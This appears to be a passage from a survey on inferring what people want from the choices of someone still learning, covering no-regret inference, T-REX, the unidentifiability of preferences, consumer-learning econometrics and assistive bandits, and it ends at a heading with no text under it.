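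This learner is an extreme case, since someone new to the district would need luck to pick the better café at once and never try the other, but the no-regret assumption still allows for her. Requiring some exploration wouldn't fix this, because an explore-then-commit learner's choices don't reveal the gap either.

### Two ways to find the gap

Changing prices can supply the missing information. Suppose each café posts its price for the day, measured on the same scale as her enjoyment. If she goes to the Anchor when it costs 0.1 more than the Bell, but to the Bell when the Anchor costs 0.3 more, she probably values lunch at the Anchor between 0.1 and 0.3 more than lunch at the Bell.

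*Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2019) turns this into an algorithm for predicting how advertisers will respond when costs change. The algorithm keeps a list of all the values that fit an advertiser's choices so far, given a limit f on her regret. Each round, it predicts the option that would be best at the new prices under the largest share of those values. When the prediction is wrong, the advertiser's choice rules out some of the values.

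With k options, Alaei and colleagues prove that the algorithm's total regret is at most a constant times k⁴ × (f(T) + 1) × log T. The average regret per round therefore shrinks to zero if the learner's own regret grows slowly enough, as it does for the woman choosing between cafés. But the constant is large. For two cafés and a woman who loses 20 points over 10,000 days, the proven limit on the observer's loss is more than 400,000 points, far more than it could lose on 10,000 lunches worth at most 1 point each. The theorem therefore shows that learning from changing prices is possible, but doesn't show that it is quick. Practical versions may do better. Hartline reports that a 2021 method by Noti and Syrgkanis was more accurate than classical methods at predicting how advertisers would behave after changes in supply and other conditions.

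Even if prices don't change, the observer can find the gap as long as the learner keeps making mistakes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' Boltzmann learner keeps making them because her β stays the same even as her estimates approach the true values. The observer counts how often she picks each option and inverts the Boltzmann formula, treating her as if she had known the values all along.

Suppose a woman with β = 5 believes for her first 100 days that the two cafés are equally good, and then learns that the Anchor is better by 0.2. She splits her first 100 lunches evenly and afterwards goes to the Bell 27% of the time. If her visits match these rates, the observer estimates the gap at 0.09 after 200 days, 0.18 after 1,000 and 0.198 after 10,000.

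Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the learner's own errors add up to no more than about √T, the observer's errors add up to about √(T log T). The observer's average error then shrinks almost as fast as 1/√T. By their formula, after 10,000 days an observer of the woman above could be 95% sure that its estimate for each café was within about 0.08 of the truth. They prove a similar result for tasks with several situations. That result covers the total reward that follows each action and gives less weight to situations the learner rarely enters.

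The observer must already know β and the sum of the rewards, because the learner's choices don't reveal either. The guarantee holds only once she has tried every option, and it is weak if she picks some of them very rarely. It also requires that she keep going to the worse café on 27% of days forever, even after she learns that it is worse, which a no-regret learner would not do.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that a better method exists for Boltzmann learners, one that would predict the choices of a fully informed Boltzmann-rational person with a total error, measured by KL divergence, that grows no faster than √T. They state one version of the conjecture for simple choices and another for tasks with several situations, and have proved neither. They also leave open whether their existing bounds are as tight as possible and whether all their results carry over to payoffs that vary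 at random.

### Assuming only that people improve

An observer could make an even weaker assumption than low regret, which is that a person's later attempts are better than her earlier ones, because people usually get better with practice. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption with a method called T-REX in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*.

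T-REX starts with a ranked list of attempts and trains a neural network to give higher total rewards to higher-ranked attempts. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with each attempt's total reward as its score.

A person could rank the attempts, but Brown and colleagues also tried ranking them by the order in which they took place. The observer then needs no ratings and has to know only what happened, not which actions the learner took. T-REX compares short clips from the attempts, so a few attempts provide thousands of training examples.

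T-REX infers a reward function from what distinguishes good attempts from bad ones, whereas standard IRL infers one that makes the learner's behaviour look nearly optimal. T-REX can therefore, in principle, favour behaviour better than anything the learner did. It also rules out a reward function that gives zero to everything, because that function wouldn't rank any attempt above another.

Brown and colleagues recorded a program as it learned to make simulated robots run. They gave their method, T-REX, only the program's worst attempts, and it inferred a reward function from them. They then trained a new program on that reward function plus the simulator's usual penalty for effort. The table shows how far the robots travelled.

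| Robot | Attempts observed | Learner's best attempt | After T-REX, ordered by time | After T-REX, ordered by true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9 | 12.5 | 51.4 | 46.9 |
| HalfCheetah | 12 | 45.0 | 54.9 | 61.6 |
| HalfCheetah | 24 | 89.9 | 154.7 | 143.4 |
| Hopper | 9 | 3.7 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Hopper | 12 | 5.4 | 11.4 | 10.1 |
| Hopper | 18 | 8.0 | 11.2 | 15.8 |
| Ant | 12 | 1.6 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
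| Ant | 40 | 54.6 | 1.3 | 7.3 |

When the attempts were ranked by time, the new program beat the learner's best attempt in seven of the eight tests. In most tests, it did about as well as when the attempts were ranked by their true scores. This is a strong result for such a weak assumption. The successes included Hopper, where the method of Jacq and colleagues failed despite assuming much more about how a learner improves.

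The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot. From 40 attempts, the best of which covered 54.6 units, T-REX produced a robot that barely moved. Ranking the attempts by time can't be the only reason, because the true ranking also led to a poor result. Brown and colleagues found that the inferred rewards followed the true ones less closely for Ant than for the other robots.

T-REX can tolerate some setbacks. When Brown and colleagues deliberately put some pairs of Hopper's attempts in the wrong order, T-REX still performed well until about 15% of the pairs were wrong. Suppose a pianist makes ten weekly recordings, which form 45 pairs. If a new fingering makes weeks four and five worse than the first three, six pairs (13%) are in the wrong order. If the same setback comes in weeks six and seven and makes them worse than the first five, ten pairs (22%) are. These ordering errors also share a cause,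 unlike the random swaps in the experiment, so T-REX might learn to reward the new fingering itself.

More generally, T-REX may reward anything that tends to go with improvement. In the video game Pong, it rewarded long games that neither side clearly won, even though Brown and colleagues had given it the true ranking. Ranking by time order adds more of these accidental correlations. If a driver improves between September and December, her later trips are also darker and colder, and the ranking can't rule out that she enjoys driving in the dark.

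Brown and colleagues also did not test time order on people. They gave T-REX recordings of novices playing five Atari games, but ranked the recordings by score. The resulting programs beat the best novice in three of the games.

Later researchers have mostly used progress within a single attempt rather than improvement from one attempt to the next. *Rank2Reward* (2024) and *TimeRewarder* (2025) learn from videos of people or robots who already know the task, and assume that later frames in a video show more progress than earlier ones. This lets them learn, for example, how close a cup is to the shelf. *TROFI* (2025) adapts T-REX to learning from a fixed set of recordings, but still needs someone to rank some of them.

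*Learning rewards for robotic ultrasound scanning using probabilistic temporal ranking* (2020) is closer to the case of a learner. It assumes only that things generally improve during a demonstration, not that every step is better than the last. One of its tests used a simulated demonstrator that had to explore a grid before it could exploit what it had found. The weaker assumption helps in that case because the observer doesn't have to treat every step of the search as progress.

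### People who never get it right

Each of these methods relies on the person eventually choosing the better option, or at least choosing it more often over time. Someone who gave up on the better option U after one bad try and has chosen K ever since does neither. Copying, counting and time order would all lead the observer to conclude that K is better.

The search engine can't catch such a mistake, even though it knows what every other bid would have won and cost, because it can't calculate an advertiser's regret without knowing what a click is worth to her. Suppose a click is really worth £1.50 to the advertiser who got 100 clicks for £60. She tried the higher bid once, made no sales that day and never tried it again. At her true value, the 40 extra clicks would have been worth £60 and cost £40, so she has £20 of regret. But the search engine's data shows only that her bids fit a value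 between 75p and £1 with no regret.

To include her true value, it would have to allow for £20 of regret. Any value from 25p to £1.50 would then fit her bids.

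## Can the way people learn be estimated from their behaviour?

An observer that doesn't know how a person learns could try to estimate both her learning rule and her reward function from her choices. This is difficult because different combinations of the two can often predict exactly the same choices.

Economists have faced this problem in explaining why customers stay on a pricing plan that doesn't suit them. In *Learning Models*, a survey of research on consumers who are still learning, Ching, Erdem and Keane (2013) describe two explanations. Goettler and Clay found that it would take a switching cost of $208 a month to explain why no customers switched. Grubb and Osborne suggested instead that customers don't reconsider their plan every month, in which case they may hardly mind switching.

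### Opposite wants, identical choices

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that without further assumptions the record rules out no reward function at all. Like Giles and Chan, they speak of a planner, p, that turns a reward function R into a policy π. A situation can include everything that has happened to the person so far, so a learning rule also counts as a planner. The theorem is:

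for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π

The proof takes one line. Let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

Suppose both of the woman's options, K and U, pay in coins. As before, she picks U until her blanks (tries that pay nothing) outnumber her coins, then picks K for good. At least four explanations fit her choices.

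| What she wants | How she learns and chooses |
|---|---|
| Coins | She estimates how much she will like each option and picks the one with the higher estimate |
| To avoid coins | She makes her estimates in the same way but picks the option with the lower one |
| Nothing in particular | She picks U until blanks outnumber coins, then K, whatever the results are worth to her |
| To pick U until blanks outnumber coins, and K afterwards | She picks whatever she wants most at that moment |

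All four give the same choice after every possible run of coins and blanks, so watching her for longer can't separate them. Telling her that U pays seven times in ten wouldn't help either. That test worked earlier only because each observer had already settled on a planner. Here, a woman who wants coins and a woman who wants to avoid them but chooses backwards would both return to U. The theorem holds even though Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation.

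An assistant also can't rule out high regret by acting cautiously, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes its regret at least half the worst possible regret.

### Why not take the simplest explanation?

Three of the four explanations look contrived, and scientists usually deal with this by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring simplicity doesn't solve the problem. They measure something's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of it.

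Any combination of wants and a learning rule that fits her behaviour also gives a program that produces it. A few more instructions turn that program into the third explanation, in which she follows a fixed routine, or the fourth, in which she wants to follow it, so both are almost as short as the shortest explanation. The second explanation needs only two minus signs, one to reverse her wants and one to reverse her choices. This all assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language that expresses the right answer in a single character. Counting the program's running time as well as its length doesn't change the conclusion.

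They also argue, without proving it, that the explanation most people would accept is much longer than the contrived ones, because it has to specify which of her habits are mistakes and how bad they are. People's mistakes take a lot of detail to describe. For example, irrelevant digits of their social security number affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Giving up on U after one blank might be an error, or it might be reasonable caution in someone who dislikes uncertainty.

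Critics have replied that the same argument would work against physics. The true laws of nature are long, and nobody has finished writing them down. One can also turn them into an absurd theory that fits just as well and is hardly any longer, such as an empty universe with a law that makes every later event happen. Yet few people conclude from this that physicists should stop preferring simple laws. If a person's choices come from wants and a learning rule, describing those two things may be the shortest way to describe the choices.

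This is a good reply to the claim that the right explanation must be longer, but it does little to solve the problem of the two minus signs. Even if the right explanation is the shortest, its exact opposite is almost as short, so simplicity gives the observer only a weak reason to choose between them. The comparison with physics also fails, because two theories that always predict the same events are equally useful to an engineer building a bridge, while an assistant that confuses wanting coins with wanting to avoid them will do the opposite of what the woman wants.

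### Assumptions that narrow it down

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as choosing sensibly. The observer can't get these from observation. People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. One example is the assumption that a person has low regret. If the woman never leaves U, this assumption rules out the idea that she wants to avoid coins, because she would then be losing on every choice.

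One way to add an assumption is to list a few possible failings. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman that infers what a person wants and, at the same time, whether she plans only a few steps ahead or gives too much weight to the present. Such a list rules out the possibility that she picks whatever she likes least, but the observer can still go wrong if her actual failing is not on it.

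In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah and three colleagues tried to avoid listing people's biases in advance by training a neural network to act as the planner. The network took a small grid world and a reward function and produced a policy, so any biases had to be somewhere inside the network. The study used simulated people. Shah explained the work in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan.

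They first trained the network and the reward function together, solely to match the behaviour. The match was good, but the reward function was more or less arbitrary, as the theorem predicts. A program that maximised it earned about zero true reward on average, the same as it would have with a random reward function.

They then tried two extra assumptions:

- The person is close to optimal. The researchers trained the network to plan perfectly before it saw any of the person's behaviour, then let it adjust to fit. Shah says this seemed to work reasonably well.
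- The observer knows what the person wants in half of the tasks. The network learns her biases from those tasks, the researchers freeze it, and the observer uses it to infer her wants in the other half.

The first assumption doesn't suit beginners, who may be far from optimal. The second looks more promising, because an experimenter can set the rewards, watch people learn and fit a learning rule to what they do. Filan mentions one method economists use to set rewards, which is to pay people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so they are worth twice as much as one, even to someone for whom £200 is not twice as good as £100.

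The observer must also assume that people learn in the same way outside the experiment. Shah told Filan that he couldn't say formally what "the same" means, because a planner that behaves quite differently in different tasks is still technically a single planner. The researchers relied on neural networks' tendency to find simple patterns. So they still needed a preference for simplicity, but the tasks with known rewards had already ruled out the reversed explanation.

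By the time of the interview, Shah had become more sympathetic to the Boltzmann model. He said a model of a person mainly needs to give every action a reasonable probability and better actions a higher one, which the Boltzmann model does. He still expected the model to learn slowly, and probably to reach the wrong reward function when people make systematic mistakes, as the woman who gave up on U did.

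### Learning about laundry detergent

Economists have estimated learning rules from real purchases since the 1980s, and most later work builds on the model in Erdem and Keane's *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (1996). According to Ching and colleagues, the data came from 167 households in Sioux Falls, South Dakota. Scanners recorded which liquid detergent each household bought, and television meters recorded which advertisements it saw. Three of the seven brands were new, so every household had brands to learn about.

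In the model, a household doesn't know how good each brand is. Every use gives it noisy evidence, because the same detergent copes better with some stains than with others, and advertisements give it weaker evidence. The household combines the evidence by Bayes' rule, so its uncertainty about a brand after n uses is

variance after n uses = 1 / (1 / initial variance + n / variance of a single use)

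If both variances on the right are 1, the household's uncertainty falls to a half after one use and to a fifth after four. Each week the household chooses a brand using the Boltzmann formula. A brand's value rises with its expected quality and falls with its price and with the household's uncertainty about it. A further term adds the value of what the household would learn by trying it.

The last two terms have opposite effects, since curiosity makes people try new brands and caution keeps them with old ones. Ching and colleagues explain that the model separates wants from learning by relying on households that already know all the brands well. These households have nothing left to learn, so their choices show how much people care about quality and price. The choices of less experienced households then show how uncertainty changes behaviour. This gets around the theorem by assuming that beginners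 and experts share the same kind of wants. It also requires households that have tried every brand often, which excludes any household that gave up on a good brand after one wash.

A household that keeps buying the same detergent may have learned that it works, or may be buying it out of habit. In the Bayesian learning model, the number of past uses matters but their timing does not. In a standard model of habit, recent purchases count more. Suppose two households have each washed with Surf five times, one household last winter and the other last month. If their experiences were equally good, the learning model treats them alike, while the habit model predicts that the second household is more likely to buy Surf again.

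Erdem and Keane found that learning models fitted the data much better than this version of the habit model. On a measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the habit model scored 7,531. A learning model in which households think only about the current purchase scored 7,384, and one in which they plan ahead scored 7,378. The gap between the two learning models is so small that the data give little evidence on whether households experiment on purpose.

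The two kinds of model also give different results for advertising. In the habit model, advertising had no significant effect. When Erdem and Keane used the learning model to simulate a large increase in advertising for Surf, sales changed little for about four months but had risen substantially by the seventh or eighth month.

The timing test depends on people having good memories. Ching and colleagues describe a later model in which consumers gradually forget, so recent purchases count for more, as they do with habit. A household that forgets what it has learned could then look like one that never learned.

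Osborne (2011) looked for another difference between learning and finding it a nuisance to switch brands. The nuisance makes a household's choice depend on which brand it bought last, whereas learning makes it depend also on which brands the household has ever tried. Someone who tries a new detergent in March and goes back to the old one in April is no longer in the habit of buying the new one but still knows what it is like. According to Ching and colleagues, Osborne found evidence of both learning and switching costs in detergent purchases. Ignoring learning led to underestimating, by up to 45%, how strongly a change in one brand's price affects sales of another.

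The households that stick with Surf may have preferred it from the beginning. Ching and colleagues think it unlikely that people are born with brand preferences. In their model, households that start with identical beliefs develop different ones because some had better luck with a brand than others did.

But the data can't prove this. Chamberlain showed in 1984 that, for choices like these, fixed tastes can always explain the record without any effect of past purchases on later ones, as long as tastes can vary across households in a sufficiently complicated way. To find any learning, economists have to limit how complicated this variation can be. Ching and colleagues accept this, and say that any reading of the data depends on the model.

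Erdem and Keane also had to set some of the numbers themselves rather than estimate them from the data. They assumed that households' initial expectations matched the average true quality of the brands. They tried to estimate how much households care about the future and got a weekly discount factor of 1.001, with a standard error of 0.02. Within one standard error of that estimate, a benefit a year from now could be worth anywhere from 0.37 to 2.9 times as much as the same benefit today. They fixed the factor at 0.995 instead.

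### Learning which drug works

Crawford and Shum (2005), in *Uncertainty and Learning in Pharmaceutical Demand*, studied the choice of drugs for stomach ulcers and related conditions, where a mistaken view can do more harm than it does with detergent. Their data cover 34,972 patients and 98,634 prescriptions in Rome between 1990 and 1992. They treat the patient and her doctor as one decision-maker who doesn't know in advance how well each drug will relieve the patient's symptoms or how much it will help her recover.

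There are possible signs of learning in the raw data. Among patients who received eight prescriptions, 10% changed drugs at the second, 8.8% at the third and only 3.1% at the fourth. The rate then rose again. Crawford and Shum suggest that the early changes were experiments and that the later ones were made by patients who had found that their drug wasn't working.

In the model, patients learn fast. The standard deviation of symptom relief across patients is 1.57, and the noise in a single prescription of ranitidine, the most popular drug, has a standard deviation of 1.00. By the formula for detergent, one prescription reduces the variance from 2.48 to 0.71, which removes more than two thirds of the uncertainty. But 54% of patients never had a second prescription, which would have shown how they reacted to the first.

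Patients also rarely changed drugs. Depending on the drug, 75% to 94% of prescriptions repeated the previous one. Crawford and Shum assume that patients' initial expectations are right on average, so a first prescription is as likely to please as to disappoint. Under that assumption, trying a drug shouldn't by itself make patients more likely to choose it, but it made them much more likely to. Crawford and Shum conclude that patients are cautious and prefer a drug whose effects they know. But their model has no separate term for habit, so if some doctors simply renewed the last prescription, the estimate of caution would include that too.

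Differences between patients caused a more visible problem. Many people took one of the older, milder drugs once and never came back. A model in which everyone is equally ill gives the estimate that these drugs are very good at curing people, which contradicts the medical evidence. Crawford and Shum therefore allowed for four types of patient. The largest group, 59% of patients, had a 43% chance of recovery at the start of treatment, while the next largest, 34%, had a 13% chance. This sharply lowered the estimated power to cure of the older drugs, which had seemed effective because the people who took them were about to get better anyway.

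The assumption that expectations are right on average matters most for anyone who wants to learn what is good for patients. The model estimates initial expectations largely from first prescriptions, then assumes they are correct for patients as a whole. If every doctor in Rome had wrongly believed that a drug was harsh on the stomach, few would have prescribed it, and the model could have wrongly estimated that it was harsh. Crawford and Shum relaxed the assumption for omeprazole, which was new. Doctors' estimated opinion of how well it cured patients rose over the two and a half years, but the model still assumes that their opinion in the last six months was correct.

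Under these assumptions, Crawford and Shum find that simulated patients who could experiment did about as well as patients who knew from the start which drug suited them.

### Learning whom to treat

Economists usually choose a learning rule and then estimate its parameters. In *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2022) also tried to estimate how people learn without choosing a rule first. They used records of US liver transplants from 1995 to 2020. Each time a liver became available, decision-makers chose a patient from the waiting list. The observer sees eight facts about each possible match, including the patient's age and several blood tests, but not how the decision-makers judged the outcomes.

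The observer assumes that decision-makers score each patient by a weighted sum of these facts and choose by the Boltzmann formula. The weights represent what the decision-makers currently believe makes a good match. One version of the observer assumes that they update these beliefs by Bayes' rule. The other assumes only that the weights usually change smoothly over time.

In the second version's estimates, two blood tests, INR (which measures clotting) and creatinine (which reflects kidney function), mattered least in 2000, gained importance over the following years, lost some towards 2010 and regained it after 2015. These changes match the history of transplant policy, which the observer wasn't given. A scoring system that relies heavily on both tests came into use in 2002. Doctors then increasingly used exceptions to it, and a 2015 rule capped those exceptions.

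Nobody knows what the real decision-makers believed, so Hüyük and colleagues tested accuracy with simulated decision-makers who chose among real patients. The table shows the average error in the estimated beliefs for three of the seven kinds of simulated decision-maker they tried.

| How the simulated decision-maker learned | Guessing equal weights | Observer that ignores learning | Observer that assumes Bayes' rule | Observer that assumes smooth change |
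|---|---|---|---|---|
| By Bayes' rule, with some exploration | 0.395 | 0.206 | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| All at once, partway through | 0.238 | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.150 |
| Gradually, then forgot some of it | 0.238 | 0.154 | 0.147 | 0.140 |

Each observer did best when its assumption was roughly right. Assuming smooth change was the safer choice, and the observer that did so performed well even when the change was sudden. But modelling the learning hardly helped in the last row.

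The observer that makes the weaker assumption, smooth change, can track what decision-makers believe, but it doesn't estimate which weights would really be best for patients. The observer that assumes Bayes' rule does, because under that rule beliefs move towards the truth in a predictable way. Its estimates were more accurate than those of the observer that ignores learning for all seven kinds of decision-maker, but only just for the one that forgot (0.246 against 0.251). Brown and colleagues' T-REX, which assumes that later choices lead to better results, did far worse than guessing. That assumption can fail if later patients are sicker, even when decisions have improved.

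It's also unclear whether the real records show learning. When INR gained importance after 2002, doctors may have come to believe that it mattered, or may have been following the new scoring system. Either would change the weights in the same way. Hüyük and colleagues say that their method describes how people are in effect behaving, not what they intend.

### Is good prediction enough?

A large neural network trained on enough human choices might predict learners better than any rule an economist could write down, but accurate predictions alone wouldn't show what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who predicts perfectly, and that observer still can't tell a woman who wants coins from one who wants to avoid them. Steinhardt and Evans used the example of the boring task to make a similar point about predictions that are very good but not perfect.

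Prediction can help an observer choose between explanations already specified, as when the learning model made better predictions about detergent than the habit model did. It can also show that an explanation is wrong. But the observer can't tell from a model's accurate predictions which part of the model represents what the person wants.

To infer a reward function R, the observer needs P(behaviour | R), the probability of a person's behaviour given what they want. Whether a network can learn this depends on its training data. Shopping records don't include R, so a network trained on them learns only which choices tend to follow which, and the observer has no P(behaviour | R) to invert. Experiments in which the researchers set the payoffs provide data on both payoffs and choices, so a network trained on them can learn how payoffs lead to choices. This is Shah and colleagues' second assumption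 on a larger scale.

Paid experiments can show how people learn only if participants want nothing beyond what the researchers pay them for. The players who kept overbidding in Nisan and Noti's advertising experiment may have wanted to win as well as to earn money. A network trained on the assumption that they wanted only money would learn that people in their position overbid by mistake, and would then wrongly correct for this in others who like to win.

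## How should an assistant act while the person is still learning?

Unlike an observer, an assistant acts on a learner's choices as well as interpreting them, and its actions affect what she finds out next. If a booking app always reserves the café she usually asks for, she will learn nothing more about the other café.

### When only the person knows what she wants

Much of the theory of assistance builds on the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues defined in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). A human and a machine act together and receive the same reward, but only the human knows the reward function. The machine starts with a probability for each candidate reward function and updates these probabilities as it watches the human act. Because they share a reward, both gain when she teaches and the machine learns.

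In one example, a person and a machine make office supplies. A paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. She makes two items, then the machine makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The machine infers that she prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the machine infers that she values the two kinds about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Under the best joint plan, she makes one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between 41/92 and 51/92 to her.

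Even someone who knows exactly what she wants shouldn't always demonstrate a task to a machine the way an expert would perform it. In a simulated navigation task with three features, the machine's regret was 11.3 after expert demonstrations and 0.2 after demonstrations designed to teach.

In 2017 Hadfield-Menell proposed a project about people who don't know their own reward function, and an intern, Lawrence Chan, took it on. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, Chan gives the example of durian, a fruit that people can't be sure they like until they taste it.

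If neither the person nor the machine knows the reward function, the person can't teach the machine what she hasn't yet discovered. The machine's calculation also becomes much harder. In the original game, it tracks how likely each reward function is. Here it must also track what she might believe about her reward function, which depends on everything she has experienced. Chan recalls that the standard software of the time performed very poorly on problems of this size.

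### The assistive bandit

Chan and colleagues therefore studied a simple version, the assistive multi-armed bandit. Each round has three steps:

1. The person suggests an arm, based on which arms the assistant has pulled so far and what they paid.
2. The assistant sees her suggestion and pulls an arm, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees which arm it pulled and what the arm paid. The assistant doesn't see the payoff.

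Suppose the woman choosing between the Anchor and the Bell uses an app to book lunch. She asks for the Anchor, but the app can book either café. She eats wherever it books, and the app gets no feedback on whether she enjoyed it. Regret depends on where she eats, not on what she asked for.

Helping her would be easy if she already knew both cafés. The app could book whichever one she had asked for most often. Chan and colleagues prove that if her requests are independent and favour the best arm, the expected total regret is at most

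Σ (gap between the best arm and arm i) / (√f(best) − √f(i))²

where f is how often she asks for each arm and the sum runs over the worse arms. The chance that a worse arm leads the count shrinks exponentially, so adding up the expected losses over all rounds gives a finite total. The Boltzmann-rational colleague who asks for the Anchor on 73% of days would lose at most 1.8 points in his whole life. Without the app, he loses 538 in 10,000 days.

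The same rule can keep a learner on the worse option. In the earlier choice between K and U, the learner's first try of U has a 0.3 probability of giving no reward, in which case she asks for K next. Each option then has one request. If the assistant breaks ties in favour of her latest request, it pulls K, and her next request puts K ahead in the count. From then on they both keep choosing K, losing an average of 0.2 in reward per round. Chan and colleagues' proof likewise shows that a greedy learner and this assistant have a positive probability of both choosing the known arm, and that once they do, they never leave it.

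An assistant can prevent this by making sure she keeps trying every arm. It reserves some rounds for each arm, less and less often but without ever stopping, and otherwise pulls the arm she has requested most. For example, with two arms, it could reserve rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and alternate between the arms in those rounds, which gives 50 tries of each in 10,000 rounds. Because the tries never stop, her average for each arm approaches the true value. She then asks for the best arm most often, and the assistant eventually pulls it in every unreserved round. The share of reserved rounds falls toward zero, so average regret does too.

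The woman who gave up on U would probably come back to it quickly. U pays seven times in ten, and one more try that pays would raise her estimate of it from one third to one half. That would tie U with K, and she breaks ties in favor of U.

The theorem requires only that she ask for the arm with the best average so far more often than any other arm, so she can still make many mistakes. But it assumes that she learns as much from lunches the app chose as from those she chose herself, and someone annoyed at being sent to the Bell may not judge it fairly. The theorem also doesn't limit how long success takes. If she has asked for K 1,000 times before changing her mind, she must ask for U about 1,000 times before the assistant follows.

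### A poor strategy that is easy to assist

A learner who does badly alone can be easy to help. One example is a learner who follows win-stay, lose-shift, repeating a choice only if it just turned out well. Suppose lunch is good 70% of the time at the Anchor and 50% of the time at the Bell. A woman who follows this rule alone leaves the Anchor after 30% of her lunches there and the Bell after 50%. In the long run she eats at the Bell on 37.5% of days, and over 10,000 days she has about 750 fewer good lunches than if she always ate at the Anchor.

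However, her requests reveal every payoff. If the app booked the Anchor yesterday, asking for it again means lunch was good, and asking for the Bell means it was bad. The assistant can therefore use the best possible bandit strategy as if it had seen the payoffs. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can match the lowest regret any learner could achieve.

She could do just as well by asking for the Anchor after every good lunch and the Bell after every bad one, wherever she had eaten. Her requests would then be ratings, so the app might as well ask her how lunch was. The assistive bandit rules out such questions. Yao, Li and colleagues (2021) note in *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* that few users bother to give detailed feedback, so the restriction is realistic for many services. If a person is willing to answer, asking removes much of the difficulty.

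If her choices reveal too little, no assistant can help her reliably. Chan and colleagues measure what they reveal in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If the best of N arms is equally likely to be any of them, and the assistant is to pull a wrong arm with probability at most f, her choices must carry at least

(1 − f) × log₂ N − 1 bits

about which arm is best. The proof uses Fano's inequality, a standard limit on how well anyone can guess an unknown from partial information. With 1,000 films and a 10% error rate, the limit is just under 8 bits. A viewer who only accepts or rejects suggestions gives at most one bit each time, so she must respond at least eight times. With two options the formula gives a negative number, so it sets no limit.

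An assistant can't learn more from the person's choices about which arm is best than her own experience reveals. If it never lets her try an arm, it can't expect to learn from her that the arm is good.

### Right and wrong models of the learner

Chan and colleagues then trained neural networks to act as assistants. Each game had four arms and 50 rounds. Training used the simulated payoffs, but a finished assistant saw only the learner's suggestions and its own pulls. The learners followed the five rules the researchers had used to test inference.

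Assisted win-stay, lose-shift had an average regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the Gittins index, the best unassisted strategy. The table shows how many points an assistant added to a learner's total payoff, depending on the rule it was trained to assist. "Informed" means the noisily optimal person from the inference tests.

| Actual learner | Trained for ε-greedy | Win-stay, lose-shift | Thompson sampling | Upper credible limit | Gittins index | Informed |
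|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0.94 | 3.75 | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | 1.76 | −1.19 | 2.51 | 2.43 | 0.74 | 1.28 |
| Gittins index | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Informed | 0.24 | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.28 | −3.09 | 1.46 |

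An assistant trained for the rule a learner actually used helped four of the five learners. The exception, which used the Gittins index, had little room to improve and did slightly worse with help. Chan and colleagues attribute the loss to imperfect training. Assistants that treated learners as already informed left four of the five worse off than they would have been with no help.

Knowing that the person is learning isn't enough, though. The assistant did harm in 11 of the 20 combinations in which it expected a learner but assumed the wrong learning rule. The safest wrong guess was ε-greedy, which helped the other three learners that had much room to improve. So an engineer who doesn't know how users learn can't expect a randomly chosen learning model to beat leaving them alone.

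The information limit also seemed to matter in practice. Among a dozen variants of the learning rules, those whose first five choices revealed more about the best arm tended to have lower regret when assisted (correlation −0.82). Learners who chose less randomly were generally easier to help.

In another version of the game, the assistant moves first and either pulls an arm itself or lets the person choose. It can learn about her only in rounds when she chooses. The trained assistants first pulled the arms about equally often so that she got a good idea of each one, then let her choose and watched, and finally pulled the arm she seemed to prefer until the game ended. An assistant trained for a person who already knew the arms skipped the first step.

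### Chan's second thoughts

Chan later criticized the paper in a retrospective, writing that limiting the project to bandits helped get it published but cut most of what made the original idea interesting. Almost nobody in AI safety built on it. Chan thinks this was mainly because assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings. Developers instead adopted RLHF, which has no person acting alongside the machine and doesn't represent people's uncertainty about their own preferences. Chan also thinks assistance games weren't very fruitful as theory.

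Later work on assistance games partly supports this judgement. Researchers have continued to develop these games, but usually with a person who knows her own preferences. *AssistanceZero* (2025) handles much larger games than earlier work, but its simulated human still knows the reward function she acts on. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give efficient algorithms that let a human and an assistant earn, over time, at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint plan would earn. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share if a widely held assumption about the limits of computing is true. The human's preferences in their model may change from round to round, but she always knows her current ones, and the assistant sees each reward.

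These results don't help with someone who hasn't tasted durian yet. Researchers who study recommendation and shopping have approached this problem differently.

### Suggestions to real people

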